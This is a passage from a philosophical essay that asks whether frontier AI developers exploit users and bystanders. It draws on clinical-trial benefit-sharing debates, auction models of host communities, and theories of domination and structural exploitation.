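Bystanders are also in a different position from the ice sellers' customers. The sellers did not cause the hurricane, and anyone who disliked the price could walk away no worse off. A developer adds to the danger bystanders face, and they can't decline it. The comparison with people who do nothing, the strongest part of Zwolinski's case, now counts against the developer, because someone who builds nothing leaves bystanders no worse off.

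Suppose the developer pays each bystander 10, so that she finishes 5 ahead. She still has not consented, so the full version of the claim still does not apply. A defender could drop the consent condition, but would then also have to excuse a man who takes his neighbour's car without asking and leaves slightly more money than it is worth. The developer cannot use the non-worseness claim to answer her complaint, though whether imposing a risk on her in this way is exploitation is a further question.

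### If a rival would build it anyway

A developer can reply that a world without any such system is no longer an option, because if it doesn't build one, a less careful company will. Suppose the rival's system would bring the same benefits with an expected harm of 14. Everyone exposed to the risk would then be 4 worse off than under the developer's system, and bystanders would be at −9 instead of −5.

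If the facts are right, this reply helps the developer. "No deal" now means −9 for a bystander, so a system that leaves her at −5 makes her 4 better off, and the developer can say that it benefits her. But that doesn't mean she consented, and the reply also reduces what the developer can claim to have done for everyone else. The exposed would have averaged 16 under the rival, so a developer that relies on this reply can take credit for only 4 of the 20.

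The reply depends on the developer's system replacing the rival's, which may not happen. If both companies release their systems, bystanders face both dangers, and if the risks add up, the expected harm is 24. The developer's own progress may also be one reason the rival is hurrying. If so, the rival's system is partly a result of the developer's conduct, and Zwolinski's restriction applies again.

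Even when each company's version of the reply is true, the companies together can leave people worse off. Suppose two developers have identical systems. Releasing either one would put bystanders at −5, and releasing the second would add neither harm nor benefit. Each developer can truthfully say that bystanders would be at −5 whatever it did. But bystanders would be at zero if neither developer had built anything.

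The reply also makes the standard depend on the worst company in the field. If the rival would leave a bystander at −50, a developer that leaves her at −49 has, by that standard, benefited her. The reply is also an argument for building, and it does not settle who should get the money. If the delay would have let the rival release first, fear of the rival might explain why the developer chose the fast version over the slower, safer one, but not why it kept all 80. It could have released just as early and paid part of its gains to the people exposed to the risk.

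## Reasonable availability and fair benefits in medical research abroad

Medical ethicists wrote rules for a similar problem long before anyone raised it about AI developers. A sponsor, which is a company or public agency from a rich country, tests a new treatment in a poor country. The participants may be better off than they would have been without the trial, but the treatment may be sold only in rich countries. If that happens, what does the sponsor owe the participants and their communities?

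The debate grew out of trials in the mid-1990s that tested whether a short course of AZT, an HIV drug, would stop pregnant women in poor countries passing the virus to their babies. Doctors in rich countries already used an AZT regimen they knew worked, but the trials compared the short course with a placebo. *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (London, 2005) reports a common defence of this design, which is that women on the placebo lost no care they would otherwise have had. This defence again makes the comparison with what would have happened with no deal, which here means no trial.

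Critics also doubted that the women's communities would ever get the treatment. According to *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, Annas and Grodin questioned whether countries with so little to spend on health could provide even an affordable treatment. They were partly right, because although short courses reduced transmission in some places, the World Health Organization estimated that only 1% to 35% of people in developing countries had access to preventive care, with the lowest coverage in the countries most affected by HIV.

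In *Addressing Potential Exploitation in Clinical Research on Human Subjects*, Ross (2015) separates complaints about how trials treat participants from complaints about how they treat host communities, and adds a complaint about the gap between the sponsor's gains and everyone else's. The distinction between participants and communities matters because a clinic for the town does little for a woman who received a placebo and whose baby has HIV.

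### Surfaxin and Havrix

In 2001 Discovery Laboratories proposed to test Surfaxin, a new surfactant drug, on newborns in Latin America. Healthy lungs produce surfactants and need them to absorb oxygen. As London describes the plan, the company would work in poor communities whose intensive care units were badly equipped and had no surfactants. It would modernise the units, so every baby in the trial would get better care. Half would also get Surfaxin, and the other half, roughly 325 dangerously ill newborns, would get a placebo.

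Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration defended the plan by saying that "all the people in the trial would have been better off". He was probably right if the baseline is no trial. But doctors in rich countries already used several effective surfactants, and the company could have given one to the babies in the comparison group. Compared with that kind of trial, the babies on placebo would have gone without a treatment that might have saved their lives.

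The company stood to gain a product for rich countries. London says that Surfaxin was not intended mainly for children in poor countries and was not especially suitable for them. By his account, the company responded to criticism by changing the trial's design and moving it to the United States. If so, the Latin American hospitals presumably lost their new equipment too, which is the kind of result that defenders of the non-worseness claim warn about.

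The trial of Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine, in Thailand raises a different question, which is what Thailand gained from it. The case can be troubling even if no one was denied a treatment. *Seroprevalence of Hepatitis A among Thai Population Residing Near Myanmar Border* notes that Thailand left hepatitis A vaccine out of its national immunisation programme because infections were too rare, and the vaccine too expensive, for vaccination to be cost-effective. Although people near the border may need the vaccine more, a promise to supply it would therefore have been worth rather little to most Thais.

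Lie (2010), in *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, argues that the trial could still have been justified, even though the vaccine was of little use in the country, if the trial was the most prudent way to use the country's resources to build up facilities for more important health needs. It is far from certain that this condition held, and Lie does not claim to have shown that it did.

### A medicine for those who helped to test it

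The older standard, reasonable availability, became prominent in 1993 through the international research ethics guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Sponsors were expected to agree before a trial began that the host community or country would have reasonable access to any product that tested successfully. They could make an exception if they justified it and everyone concerned agreed in advance.

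The reasonable availability rule exists to stop poor communities from bearing the risks of developing other people's medicines. Its defenders usually pair it with a responsiveness requirement, which says that a trial in a poor country must address the health needs or priorities of the community that hosts it. Wendler and Shah (2017), in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, explain that responsiveness gives the sponsor a reason to be in that community other than the fact that its people are poor and easy to recruit, while reasonable availability is meant to ensure that the community gets something back. A company satisfies both requirements if it tests a malaria vaccine where malaria is common and then supplies it there at a price people can afford.

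There is also a practical case for this pair of rules. Wendler and Shah report Joseph Millum's argument that ethics committees already judge whether the knowledge from a trial is worth its risks, but have no comparable experience judging what a new school is worth to a village. Because the rule specifies the benefit, a desperate community also cannot easily trade it for something smaller, at least if committees allow few exceptions.

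Some campaigners wanted a strict rule. In its *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries*, the American advocacy group Public Citizen criticised a US bioethics commission for recommending a weaker standard of access after trials than the one in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics. The group pointed out that the commission was dominated by researchers from the United States, probably the country that conducts the most research abroad.

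### Any benefit, at a fair level

The rival standard began at a workshop in Malawi in March 2001, where Lie argued in a talk that ethics committees should not require a guaranteed supply of the product before approving a trial. More than 30 researchers from Africa and the United States developed the idea into the fair benefits framework, which they published in 2002.

In a longer 2004 paper, *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries*, El Setouhy, Agbenyega and colleagues object that reasonable availability is too stringent when it blocks a trial like Havrix, which might benefit the hosts in other ways even though they do not much need its product. They also object that it is too lenient when the product would be a poor return for what the hosts contributed. If few people in the host country have the disease, supplying them may cost the sponsor almost nothing, however much the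 sponsor earns from the product elsewhere.

The rule is also of little help when there is no product to supply. Early trials rarely produce a finished treatment, observational studies test no treatment, and many later trials find that a drug does not work. Wendler and Shah think unsuccessful trials may well be the majority. In all these cases, participants still bear the risks and inconvenience. Supporters of fair benefits conclude that the older rule specifies the kind of benefit when it should specify the amount.

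Their framework keeps the responsiveness requirement, but replaces reasonable availability with three principles:

- Participants and host communities must receive a fair level of benefits. The level rises with the risks and burdens they bear and with how much other people gain from their contribution.
- People in the host country must take part in deciding what the benefits will be.
- A trusted body, such as the World Health Organization, should keep a public record of earlier agreements, so that communities and committees can compare a new offer with past ones.

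Mantell's news report on the 2002 paper lists access to treatments, training for health workers, better medical facilities and jobs among the possible benefits, which a community can receive during or after the trial. Under the fair benefits framework, a community could still gain a working clinic from a failed trial, whereas under reasonable availability it might gain only the knowledge that the drug does not work.

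Some critics reply that the benefits of medical research should at least be medical. Wendler and Shah find no good reason for this. Nobody thinks a sponsor must pay its nurses in medicine, or that a factory must pay its workers in the shoes they make. Even if the benefits did have to improve health, clean water would qualify. This seems right, but the critics have a stronger objection if they are worried about who receives the benefits, since a school may be of no use to the adults who took the experimental drug. Ross proposes a more direct remedy for commercial trials, which is to treat taking part as labour and pay participants at least a locally set living wage.

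The framework keeps the responsiveness requirement, but if a school can be an adequate return, it is hard to see why the trial must also study a local disease. Wendler and Shah are unsure whether a trial that ignores local health needs but compensates its hosts well would be unethical. If responsiveness means that the disease must be a local priority, the Havrix trial, which best illustrates the case for fair benefits, may fail the framework's own test. Lie avoids this problem by counting better health facilities as a response to local needs.

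It is also hard to say what level of benefit is fair. The framework, which borrows its idea of exploitation from Wertheimer, calls for greater benefits when risks and contributions are greater, but doesn't specify how much greater. Wendler and Shah ask what would be fair for a first safety study in which ten people each take a single dose, but they offer no figure.

Defenders of fair benefits reply that no theory of fairness is accepted by everyone, so the same complaint counts against reasonable availability. It is just as unclear whether supplying a proven drug is enough to make a trial fair. They also point out that committees must judge whether participants consent voluntarily, without a formula for doing so. These are good reasons not to wait for a perfect theory. Still, reasonable availability is easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a sponsor supplied a drug without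 knowing what fairness is. To check for fair benefits, the inspector has to know how much benefit would have been enough.

### How communities bid their benefits down

London and Kevin Zollman think the framework would produce unfair deals in practice, because communities that want a trial will compete for it. They treat the search for a host as an auction.

Suppose a trial is worth 100 to its sponsor. Three communities could host it, bearing burdens equivalent to 10, 12 and 20, and the sponsor will choose the one that asks for the least in benefits. If the first community asks for benefits worth 50, the second can ask for 40 and still gain from hosting, and the first can then ask for 30. When the offers fall to 20, the third community drops out because it would gain nothing by hosting, and at 12 the second drops out too. The first community wins by asking for just under 12. It nets about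 2 and the sponsor nets about 88. Both agreed to the deal and gained from it, but the sponsor gets nearly all of the surplus.

The sponsor can expect the same return whatever form the bidding takes. London and Zollman base this claim on the revenue equivalence theorem, a standard result about auctions, in the supplementary material for *Research at the Auction Block*. Under their assumptions, the sponsor keeps, on average, the value of the trial minus the second-lowest cost. The winning community gets only the gap between its own cost and the next lowest, which shrinks as more communities join. If costs are spread evenly between 10 and 20, the average results are as follows.

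| Communities competing | Sponsor's expected gain | Winning community's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 86 | 2 |
| 9 | 88 | 1 |
| 19 | 89 | 0.5 |

Some of the assumptions are mild. Each trial must have at least two possible hosts, and nobody may enjoy risk for its own sake. Sponsors must choose the host that costs them least, but the researchers need not be greedy. They may want to be generous but have a funder that will pay only for the research itself, as London and Zollman say of the US National Institutes of Health. The most demanding assumption is that everyone knows what the trial is worth and how costs vary between communities, although each community's own cost stays private. London and Zollman point out that the framework's public record would more or less bring this about if it worked perfectly.

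A regulator might prevent the auction by making the sponsor choose one community before bargaining starts, but this would work only if the regulator also forbade the sponsor to run the trial anywhere else if the talks failed. London and Zollman consider such a rule implausibly strict, but they model it anyway.

In this second model, each side decides the least it will accept. The trial goes ahead only if the two amounts add up to no more than 100. Each side has a reason to leave nothing to bargain over, since the other side might get it. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own demand, the two amounts therefore add up to exactly 100. Many divisions meet this condition, including equal ones. If the sponsor insists on 45 and a community with costs of 10 insists on 55, each nets 45, and neither can demand more without losing the deal.

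Another community, which currently gets nothing, can undercut this equal split by offering to host the next trial for 45 instead of 55. The sponsor would then keep 55, and both it and the new host would be better off. Economists say that an outcome is in the "core" if no group could do better by making its own arrangement. The equal split is not, because the sponsor and the new host could. The undercutting stops only when the sponsor has the terms it would have chosen without knowing the community's exact cost. If costs are spread evenly from 10 to 20, the sponsor would claim 80, because every community could accept that and a higher demand would lose the sponsor more in failed talks than it gained. The host would be left with 20, which is on average 5 more than its cost.

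London and Zollman conclude that hosts would get very little even under this strict rule, but the amount depends on the costs. If costs ranged evenly from 0 to 100, the sponsor would do best to claim 50, and the communities that accepted would net 25 on average. The problem is worst when many communities could host a trial at similar and fairly low cost. London and Zollman offer almost no evidence that real trials are like this, though they do cite a reported case in which a host behaved questionably for fear that stricter standards would drive a company's future research elsewhere.

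They also think the public record would make matters worse, because a rival can use it to see exactly what to undercut. Supporters of fair benefits want the record so that a community can see when an offer is too low.

Wendler and Shah reply that critics have misread the framework. The 2002 paper said that the host community must "determine" whether its benefits are fair, and the critics took this to mean that any deal a community accepts is fair by definition. Wendler and Shah compare the community to a jury, which determines whether a defendant is guilty but does not make him guilty and can get the verdict wrong. Supporters of the framework have also said explicitly that a desperate community may consent to an exploitative trial.

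This answers the charge that the framework defines fairness as whatever the parties agree to, but not the prediction that communities will agree to too little. Someone would have to reject the low bids. In the example, a committee that required benefits worth at least 40 would stop the undercutting there, and the sponsor would still gain 60. But the committee would need to know that 40 was the right figure and have the power to refuse a trial that the community itself wanted. Wendler and Shah leave open whether it should have that power. They call the lack of a worked-out procedure the greatest challenge for the framework, but they see it as a reason for more research, not for abandoning the framework.

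Reasonable availability works better here because it sets a minimum benefit in kind, which is access to the drug. Competition could still weaken it, since a sponsor could look for a host where few people would need the drug after the trial.

### Communities that were already owed more

Even if the committee found the right figure, London would object that a fair return for hosting a trial takes the host's poverty for granted. He criticizes what he calls the minimalist view, on which a trial is fair if it harms nobody, benefits the host community and the community freely agrees to it. He counts fair benefits as a version of this view, though Wendler and Shah would dispute this. Either way, he argues, comparing the community's situation with life before the trial assumes that it was not already entitled to something better.

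Alex John London uses Amartya Sen's work on famine to show how much people's welfare depends on institutions. In the early 1980s, Sudan and Ethiopia had massive famines after food production fell by 11 or 12%. Production fell further in Botswana (17%) and Zimbabwe (38%), but neither had a famine because their governments supported people's incomes and brought in extra food. Disease follows a similar pattern, so a community's own government, or a foreign one, may owe it a remedy for its bad health.

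Sponsors may share the responsibility. London says drug companies helped negotiate the international patent agreement, and that the industry then pressed for trade sanctions or took legal action against countries that tried to use the agreement's emergency exception to get cheaper medicines. A company that did this helped create the need that makes poor communities so willing to host its trials, so Zwolinski's defence of mutually beneficial deals would not apply to it either.

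London proposes a human development approach instead. A trial in a poor country is permissible only if it helps the community's own institutions meet its members' health priorities, or meet their basic health needs under the particular conditions they live in. The duty to make a successful treatment available grows as the community's ability to provide it shrinks. If the health system cannot deliver the treatment, researchers should find partners who can help it do so, or move the trial to a place with similar needs and better facilities.

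He contrasts Surfaxin with research on vaginal microbicides, gels that would reduce a woman's risk of catching HIV during sex. Such a gel would protect women even when men were unwilling to use condoms, a need that existing products did not meet. The Latin American hospitals, however, could have helped more babies with existing treatments.

But Discovery Laboratories was not offering to pay for those treatments, so London's approach would have ruled out the trial without giving the babies anything in its place. He replies that this looks like a loss only if we assume that nobody already had a duty to help them, and that scattered benefits from trials aimed at rich countries are a very inefficient way to help the poor. This is convincing as a criticism of the whole system, but for one hospital deciding about one trial, it matters a great deal whether refusing will bring better help or none.

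Wendler and Shah argue that rich countries' duties to poor ones, which they do not deny, don't tell us what is fair in a particular trial. Imagine a sponsor that gives a life-saving drug free to everyone who cannot afford it in the two poor countries where it ran its trial, and nothing to any other poor country. If the duty comes from poverty, people in the other countries have the same claim. The sponsor could meet its general duty by giving to charity, and separately run its trials on fair terms. Wertheimer makes the same distinction. Lavery and colleagues (2010), in *'Relief of oppression'*, quote his view that "Justice relates to background situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions", but argue that researchers should take on some responsibility for the background too.

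Treating these as two separate duties works best for sponsors who had no part in making the host countries poor. It works less well for a drug company that fought against cheaper medicines, because that company owes something to the host countries themselves, and giving money to a charity elsewhere does not meet that obligation.

Angela Ballantyne, another critic of the framework, objects that it has no principle of fairness. She suggests a maximin rule, which chooses the arrangement under which the worst-off do best. *Benefit sharing* describes this approach as moving the question into global distributive justice. In the earlier example, suppose the sponsor would cancel the trial unless it kept at least 30. Under the rule, the host should get the other 70, which leaves it with 60 after its costs of 10. Unlike the fair benefits framework, this rule produces a figure, but the figure depends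 on the least the sponsor would accept, and the sponsor has an incentive to exaggerate that amount.

Perhaps the most striking criticism comes from Lie himself, whose talk gave rise to the framework. He still thinks that a guaranteed supply of the product should not be a condition of approval. But he now rejects the ideas that only the people involved in a trial matter when we judge its fairness, and that benefits should depend on contributions and risks. He says judging research differs from working out a fair price for a plumber because research exists to produce useful knowledge. A trial that gives its hosts a fair share of the benefits can still use scarce money that would have done more good elsewhere.

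Wendler and Shah answer that a country could require both. Its committees could first ask whether a trial is the best use of resources and then whether the benefits are fair. This is consistent, but it requires them to concede that passing the fair benefits test is not enough to show that a trial should go ahead.

### What the guidelines require

International guidelines still call for access to proven treatments, but they differ on who should receive it and who must provide it. Under one version of the Declaration of Helsinki, every patient in a study should be assured of the best methods the study identified, which protects participants but not others in their community. The 2013 version, since revised, placed the main responsibility for benefits after a trial on sponsors, researchers and the governments of host countries, according to *Linking international clinical research with stateless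 populations to justice in global health*. The 2002 CIOMS guidelines had placed that responsibility on sponsors and investigators, and gave others a role only in the discussions.

The revised 2016 CIOMS guidelines, as quoted by Wendler and Shah, require sponsors and researchers to "make every effort", together with governments and others, to make any product or knowledge from a trial available to the host community as soon as possible. Because the guidelines require only effort, a sponsor that makes a serious attempt and fails has still complied. Because knowledge counts, Wendler and Shah warn that sponsors whose drug turns out not to work might meet such a standard just by telling the community that it doesn't work.

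## The view that the wrong lies in power rather than in shares

A sponsor could meet all of these research standards and still decide alone where to run its trials, how much danger to accept and when to leave. The hosts might then have a complaint even if their new clinic were excellent. Some philosophers make the same point about exploitation in general, because they think a person can receive everything she is due and still be at the mercy of whoever provides it.

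Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, imagines identical twins with equal bargaining power who freely agree to toss a coin, with the loser becoming the winner's slave for life. The odds are even and nobody lies or makes a threat, so the deal is hard to fault under a theory based only on unfairness, even though one twin ends up owning the other.

Philosophical republicans, who define freedom as not living under someone else's unchecked power, have a similar example in which a kind master lets his slave do whatever he likes. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use the case to explain that the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Suppose the master also gives the slave half of what the estate earns. That is a fair share by the standard of equal division, but the master can take it back tomorrow. He could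 take back a larger share just as easily, so no payment would make the slave free.

If a developer is in anything like this position, paying the people exposed to the risk another 30 in the worked example, so that each side nets 50, would answer the complaint about shares but not the complaint about power.

### Acting on someone else's power

In *How exploiters dominate*, Vrousalis (2019) starts with a woman stuck at the bottom of a pit in the desert. A passer-by offers to pull her out if she will work for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life. A second passer-by offers $1 a day. She takes the $2. She is much better off than in the pit, and she had competing offers, but either man could have helped her without losing anything.

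On this account, the wrong has to do with the victim's reasons for acting. Doctors, teachers and coaches all have power over people, but when things go well, a patient takes her medicine because it will cure her, and that reason does not depend on what the doctor wants or could do to her. A highwayman's victim has no reason to hand over his money except the highwayman's gun. Vrousalis says that A dominates B when A gets B to treat A's power over her as her reason for doing what A wants. A exploits B when A uses this domination to get richer. A highwayman who puts his gun away before taking the money has dominated his victim without exploiting him.

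Unfairness appears nowhere in this definition. To show that it need not, Vrousalis retells the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Grasshopper sang all summer and now needs shelter. Ant has three options, with these results for each of them:

| Ant's choice | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Give shelter in return for a sweatshop contract | 12 | 2 |
| Give shelter free | 10 | 3 |

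Some egalitarians think inequalities are fair if they reflect people's own choices. By their standard, none of the three outcomes is unjust, since Grasshopper chose to sing. But if Ant is going to help at all, the sweatshop contract seems plainly worse than free shelter. The example works well against theories based only on how people came to own what they own. It is less effective against Wertheimer, who could say the terms of the contract are unfair however Grasshopper came to need shelter.

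The victim need not be poor either. Vrousalis imagines that Mark Zuckerberg knows an embarrassing secret about Bill Gates, which Zuckerberg is free to reveal, and makes Gates mow his lawn for a year in return for silence. On this account Zuckerberg exploits Gates, though Gates's wealth makes this much less urgent than the exploitation of factory workers. So a developer could exploit people who live comfortably.

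For economic cases, Vrousalis adds the condition that the exploiter must receive more labour than he gives. This has the odd result that a generous enough payment can end the exploitation while the domination continues. Suppose a billionaire offers someone on the median wage $1 million to sleep with him. At about $70 an hour, $1 million represents roughly 14,000 hours of average work, so labour flows from the billionaire to the other person. Vrousalis concludes that the billionaire dominates the other person but may not exploit them, unless his money came from exploiting others.

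The account fits some users of AI very well. Suppose a freelance translator's clients all insist on one company's system. If the company demands the right to train on her translations, she will agree because it can cut her off, and the company gains from her agreement. But the account fits bystanders badly. If criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital, the developer has not induced the patients to do anything. To say that the developer dominates them, we need an idea of domination that does not require the victim to act.

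### Leaving with a share of the assets

John Roemer's account replaces the relationship between two people with a comparison between two societies. In the version that Vrousalis quotes, the rest of society exploits a group if three things are true:

- The group would be better off than it is now if it left with its own labour and skills and its per-head share of society's alienable property, meaning things that can change hands, such as land and machines.
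- The rest of society would be worse off if it left on the same terms.
- The rest of society would be worse off if the group left with only what it actually owns.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roemer classifies exploitation by what a group would have to take with it to do better by leaving. Exploitation is feudal if people would do better with just their own possessions, as serfs would have done if their lord's "protection" was worth nothing. It is capitalist if they would need their share of the alienable property, and socialist if they would need a share of skills and talents as well.

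For frontier AI, the alienable property would include chips, data centres, training data, cash and model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Engineers would keep their skills. Suppose the exposed are 99% of the population and leave with 99% of these assets. In the worked example, the fast version produces benefits of 110, and the exposed net 20 after an expected harm of 10. Whether they would do better by leaving depends on how much of the 110 they could produce without the developer's engineers and on how leaving would change the risk.

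| After they leave | Expected harm to the exposed | Benefits they need to do better than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| They escape the old risk and run their own system safely | 0 | More than 20 |
| They bear the risk of one system | 10 | More than 30 |
| They bear the risk of their own system and the developer's | 20 | More than 40 |

The last row is possible because weights can be copied, so the people exposed to the risk could leave with the model and the developer would still have it. Even then, they would need little more than a third of the present benefits. They could probably get that much from a finished system that needs only electricity and maintenance. This is much less likely if most of the value comes from the next system, which they would have to build without the people who know how.

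The other two conditions are easier to meet, because the developer would be worse off with only 1% of the machines, and also if it lost its customers and their data. So by Roemer's test the developer exploits the people exposed to the risk, as a group, provided they could run the system tolerably well on their own.

The result is different for bystanders, who each had a net loss of 5 in the earlier breakdown. If they could leave with only their own possessions and escape the risk, they would be better off, at 0. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease might follow them. They would then lose the benefits, keep the expected harm of 10 and end up at −10, and the test would count that in the developer's favour. This can't be right. A lord who could keep raiding his serfs' village after they left would make leaving worse for them, but that wouldn't count in his favour. "Leaving" should therefore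 mean leaving the danger behind as well, even if that is physically impossible.

Bystanders still do not meet the third condition. The developer neither sells to them nor takes anything from them, so it would lose nothing if they left. It therefore does not exploit them on Roemer's account, even though it endangers them.

Jon Elster found a case in which the test gives the wrong answer. Two groups have equal assets and never trade. The puritans work hard only because they enjoy seeing lazy people whom they believe to be damned. The lazy group works little because it wrongly believes that long hours cause the puritans' grim way of life. If the lazy group left, it would be better off and the puritans would be worse off. The first two conditions therefore imply that the puritans exploit the lazy group, even though they only watch it.

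An early version of Roemer's definition avoided this by requiring that the exploiting group dominate the other. Will Kymlicka objected that this condition was ad hoc, because Roemer's moral concern was the distribution of property, and Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of dominance. He later required instead that the exploiter gain from the other group's labour. He made this change because of a case in which a poor man who would rather write poetry hires a rich man to work the poor man's small stock of capital. Roemer's test implied that the rich employee exploited his poor employer, which Roemer no longer believed. Vrousalis takes these repairs to show that Roemer kept needing an idea of who serves whom, which seems fair. Elster's example gives developers little defence, though, because they gain from the people exposed to the risk by charging them and using their data.

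### How people come to have so few options

Hillel Steiner also considers the background to a transaction, but he focuses on past injustice. In his view, A exploits B when A gains more, and B gains less, than each would have without some earlier injustice. An employer exploits a worker if he can pay her $2 an hour only because someone unjustly took away her other opportunities, but not if she earns $2 because her skills are in low demand, however poor she is.

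An illustrator takes badly paid work grading pictures for an image-generation company because she has lost her commissions. On Steiner's view, her complaint depends on why she lost them. The low wage is exploitative if a company violated her rights by training on her drawings and she lost clients to the resulting model, but not if the training was lawful competition. Steiner's account therefore cannot replace the theft charge in her case, because it applies only if that charge, or another like it, succeeds.

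According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matt Zwolinski thinks earlier injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. A contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house destroyed by arson profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner. And a rescuer who demands everything a stranded hiker owns exploits her even if her own bad planning stranded her. Defenders of Steiner can deny that the hiker is exploited, or argue that justice requires us to help people in danger whatever the cause. The second reply is more attractive, but it makes "injustice" cover nearly everything that a theory of exploitation was supposed to explain.

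Structural accounts concern present rules more than past wrongs. Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when unjust background conditions cause it. Maeve McKeown says it happens when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups to the benefit of more powerful ones. For Gabriel Wollner, it happens when the exploiter's position means she can earn as much as possible only by taking unfair advantage of others.

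Wollner's version is the most useful for AI. A developer that says competition forces it to release early is describing this kind of position. If early release takes unfair advantage of the people it endangers, competitive pressure may reduce the developer's blame, but it is also part of the evidence for the structural charge. Vrousalis makes a related point about a kindly capitalist who gives all her profits to charity. She must still get as much work as possible from her employees or lose to her competitors, so her intentions do not change the employees' position. The same would be true of a developer that planned to give its fortune away but had to keep pace with its rivals.

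Competition among developers may not give users much freedom either. Vrousalis says a structure dominates people when it survives partly by removing their undominated options. A worker without property can choose her employer but can't choose to have none. Similarly, the woman in the pit could choose between $1 and $2.

Structural accounts seem to leave nobody in particular to blame, and an example from Vrousalis helps with this weakness. He describes three weak thugs, none of whom could overpower their victim alone. One demands the man's money, gets it because the other two are standing there, and runs off without sharing it. He dominates the man by using the group's power. Similarly, a translator may be able to do without any one AI company but not without all of them, and each company can set its terms knowing this. The comparison works only if the companies have common interests and some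 way of holding to them. If one of them wins customers by offering better terms, it is no longer acting as part of the group.

### Risk at someone else's discretion

Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination can cover bystanders. Their main example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents threw rocks at self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". The cars never hurt the family, so a theory based on harm offers little support for their complaint.

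Other philosophers have said that a risk like this wrongs people by taking away safe options, such as walking down one's own street. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree, but think it also matters who controls those options. They say companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and that no law required anyone to consult the residents. On their account, imposing a risk on people dominates them when it makes their safety depend on power they cannot check.

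They look for three features in such cases. The first is a difference in power, although they allow that two drunk drivers can dominate each other. The second is dependency, which is high when escape is costly. A swimmer depends on her coach to keep her safe, but she can find another coach. The third is arbitrariness, which they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Power is arbitrary when someone can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it cannot control its use. All three features come in degrees.

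They add that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever benefits it brings. This is the most doubtful part of their account. An official who answers to nobody might order a slightly risky vaccination campaign in an epidemic and save thousands of lives. People could resent how she decided and still be glad of the campaign.

Maheshwari and Nyholm explain domination, and a person can dominate others without profiting from it. We can turn their account into one of exploitation by adding the condition that the dominator profits from the domination. In the worked example, the developer gains 18 by choosing the fast version over the safer one, and the exposed bear 8 more in expected harm. If the developer could make that choice as it pleased, it enriched itself through its power over their safety. This combined account covers bystanders, whom Roemer's test and Vrousalis's definition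 mostly leave out.

Power over strangers may not be the right kind of relation for exploitation. Vrousalis required a "systematic relationship" between exploiter and victim in 2013, and a villager who has never heard of a developer hardly seems to have one with it. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a terrorist need not threaten the same people twice to dominate them. They also think that a drunk driver dominates the people he passes, but this stretches the word, since "reckless" already describes what he did and he will be gone in a moment. Frontier AI is a better example for them, because the same companies release one system after another and the same people bear the risk each time.

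Another example suggests how strangers might even end up working for a developer. In a village that bandits attack, the farmers on the edge stand guard at night because the bandits would reach them first. Those in the middle refuse to take a turn, knowing that the others can't safely stop. Vrousalis thinks the farmers in the middle have power over those on the edge, and exploit them if that power amounts to domination. A hospital is in a similar position to the farmers on the edge if it has to pay for extra security because a developer released a system with weak safeguards. The developer saves the cost of safeguards, and the hospital does the guarding. The match is imperfect because the developer may not care whether the hospital defends itself.

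### How much power developers have

Under Pettit's conditions, a developer acts at will if it can release a system, pause its training, resume it or rewrite its own safety commitments without anyone else's permission. A voluntary pause may be an excellent decision, but it is no evidence against this, because a company that can pause on its own authority can also resume, much as the kind master can stop being kind. A pause would count against domination if someone outside the company could prolong it.

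A developer acts with impunity if it faces no penalty for its decisions. Courts, regulators, customers and investors can all impose penalties, and the prospect of these constrains the developer. But investors who stop a release to protect their money are not acting for the people exposed to the risk, who would be just as powerless if the investors changed their minds. For Pettit, the people subject to the power must control it, either directly or through institutions that answer to them. A bystander may have some control of this kind through her own government and none over a foreign one.

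Outsiders also need to know what they are checking, and developers have had a good deal of influence over that. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI produced to test AI systems. The two agreed to keep their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the published results for Meta's Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit". Neither case involved a dangerous capability, but both show that a developer can shape the evidence by which other people judge it. It would have stronger reasons to do so if a bad result could block a release.

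Law can reduce this power. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and these tests help determine whether a system may go on the market. Once these duties apply, a developer cannot freely release such systems in Europe. However, the law's constraint covers only the uses it classes as high-risk, and it was not designed to give the people exposed to the risk a say in how much risk the most capable systems should create.

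Political exclusion can itself count as domination. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the word for arrangements that shut people out of decisions and so prevent them from governing their own lives. *The Benchmark Trap* suggests that this charge could be made about benchmarks but does not try to prove it, since that would require a close study of the industry's political influence. A blanket claim that developers dominate everyone would be too strong, because the extent of their power depends on the company, the country and the decision.

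The charge is weakest for a casual user, who can close her account. It is much stronger for the translator, who would lose most of her income if she left. Bystanders cannot leave at all, so they are fully exposed to whatever discretion a developer has.

### The price of a sandwich

Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness for profit is not wrong unless the terms are also unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the sandwich seller, who profits from his customer's hunger. If the price is fair, it is very hard to see what he has done wrong.

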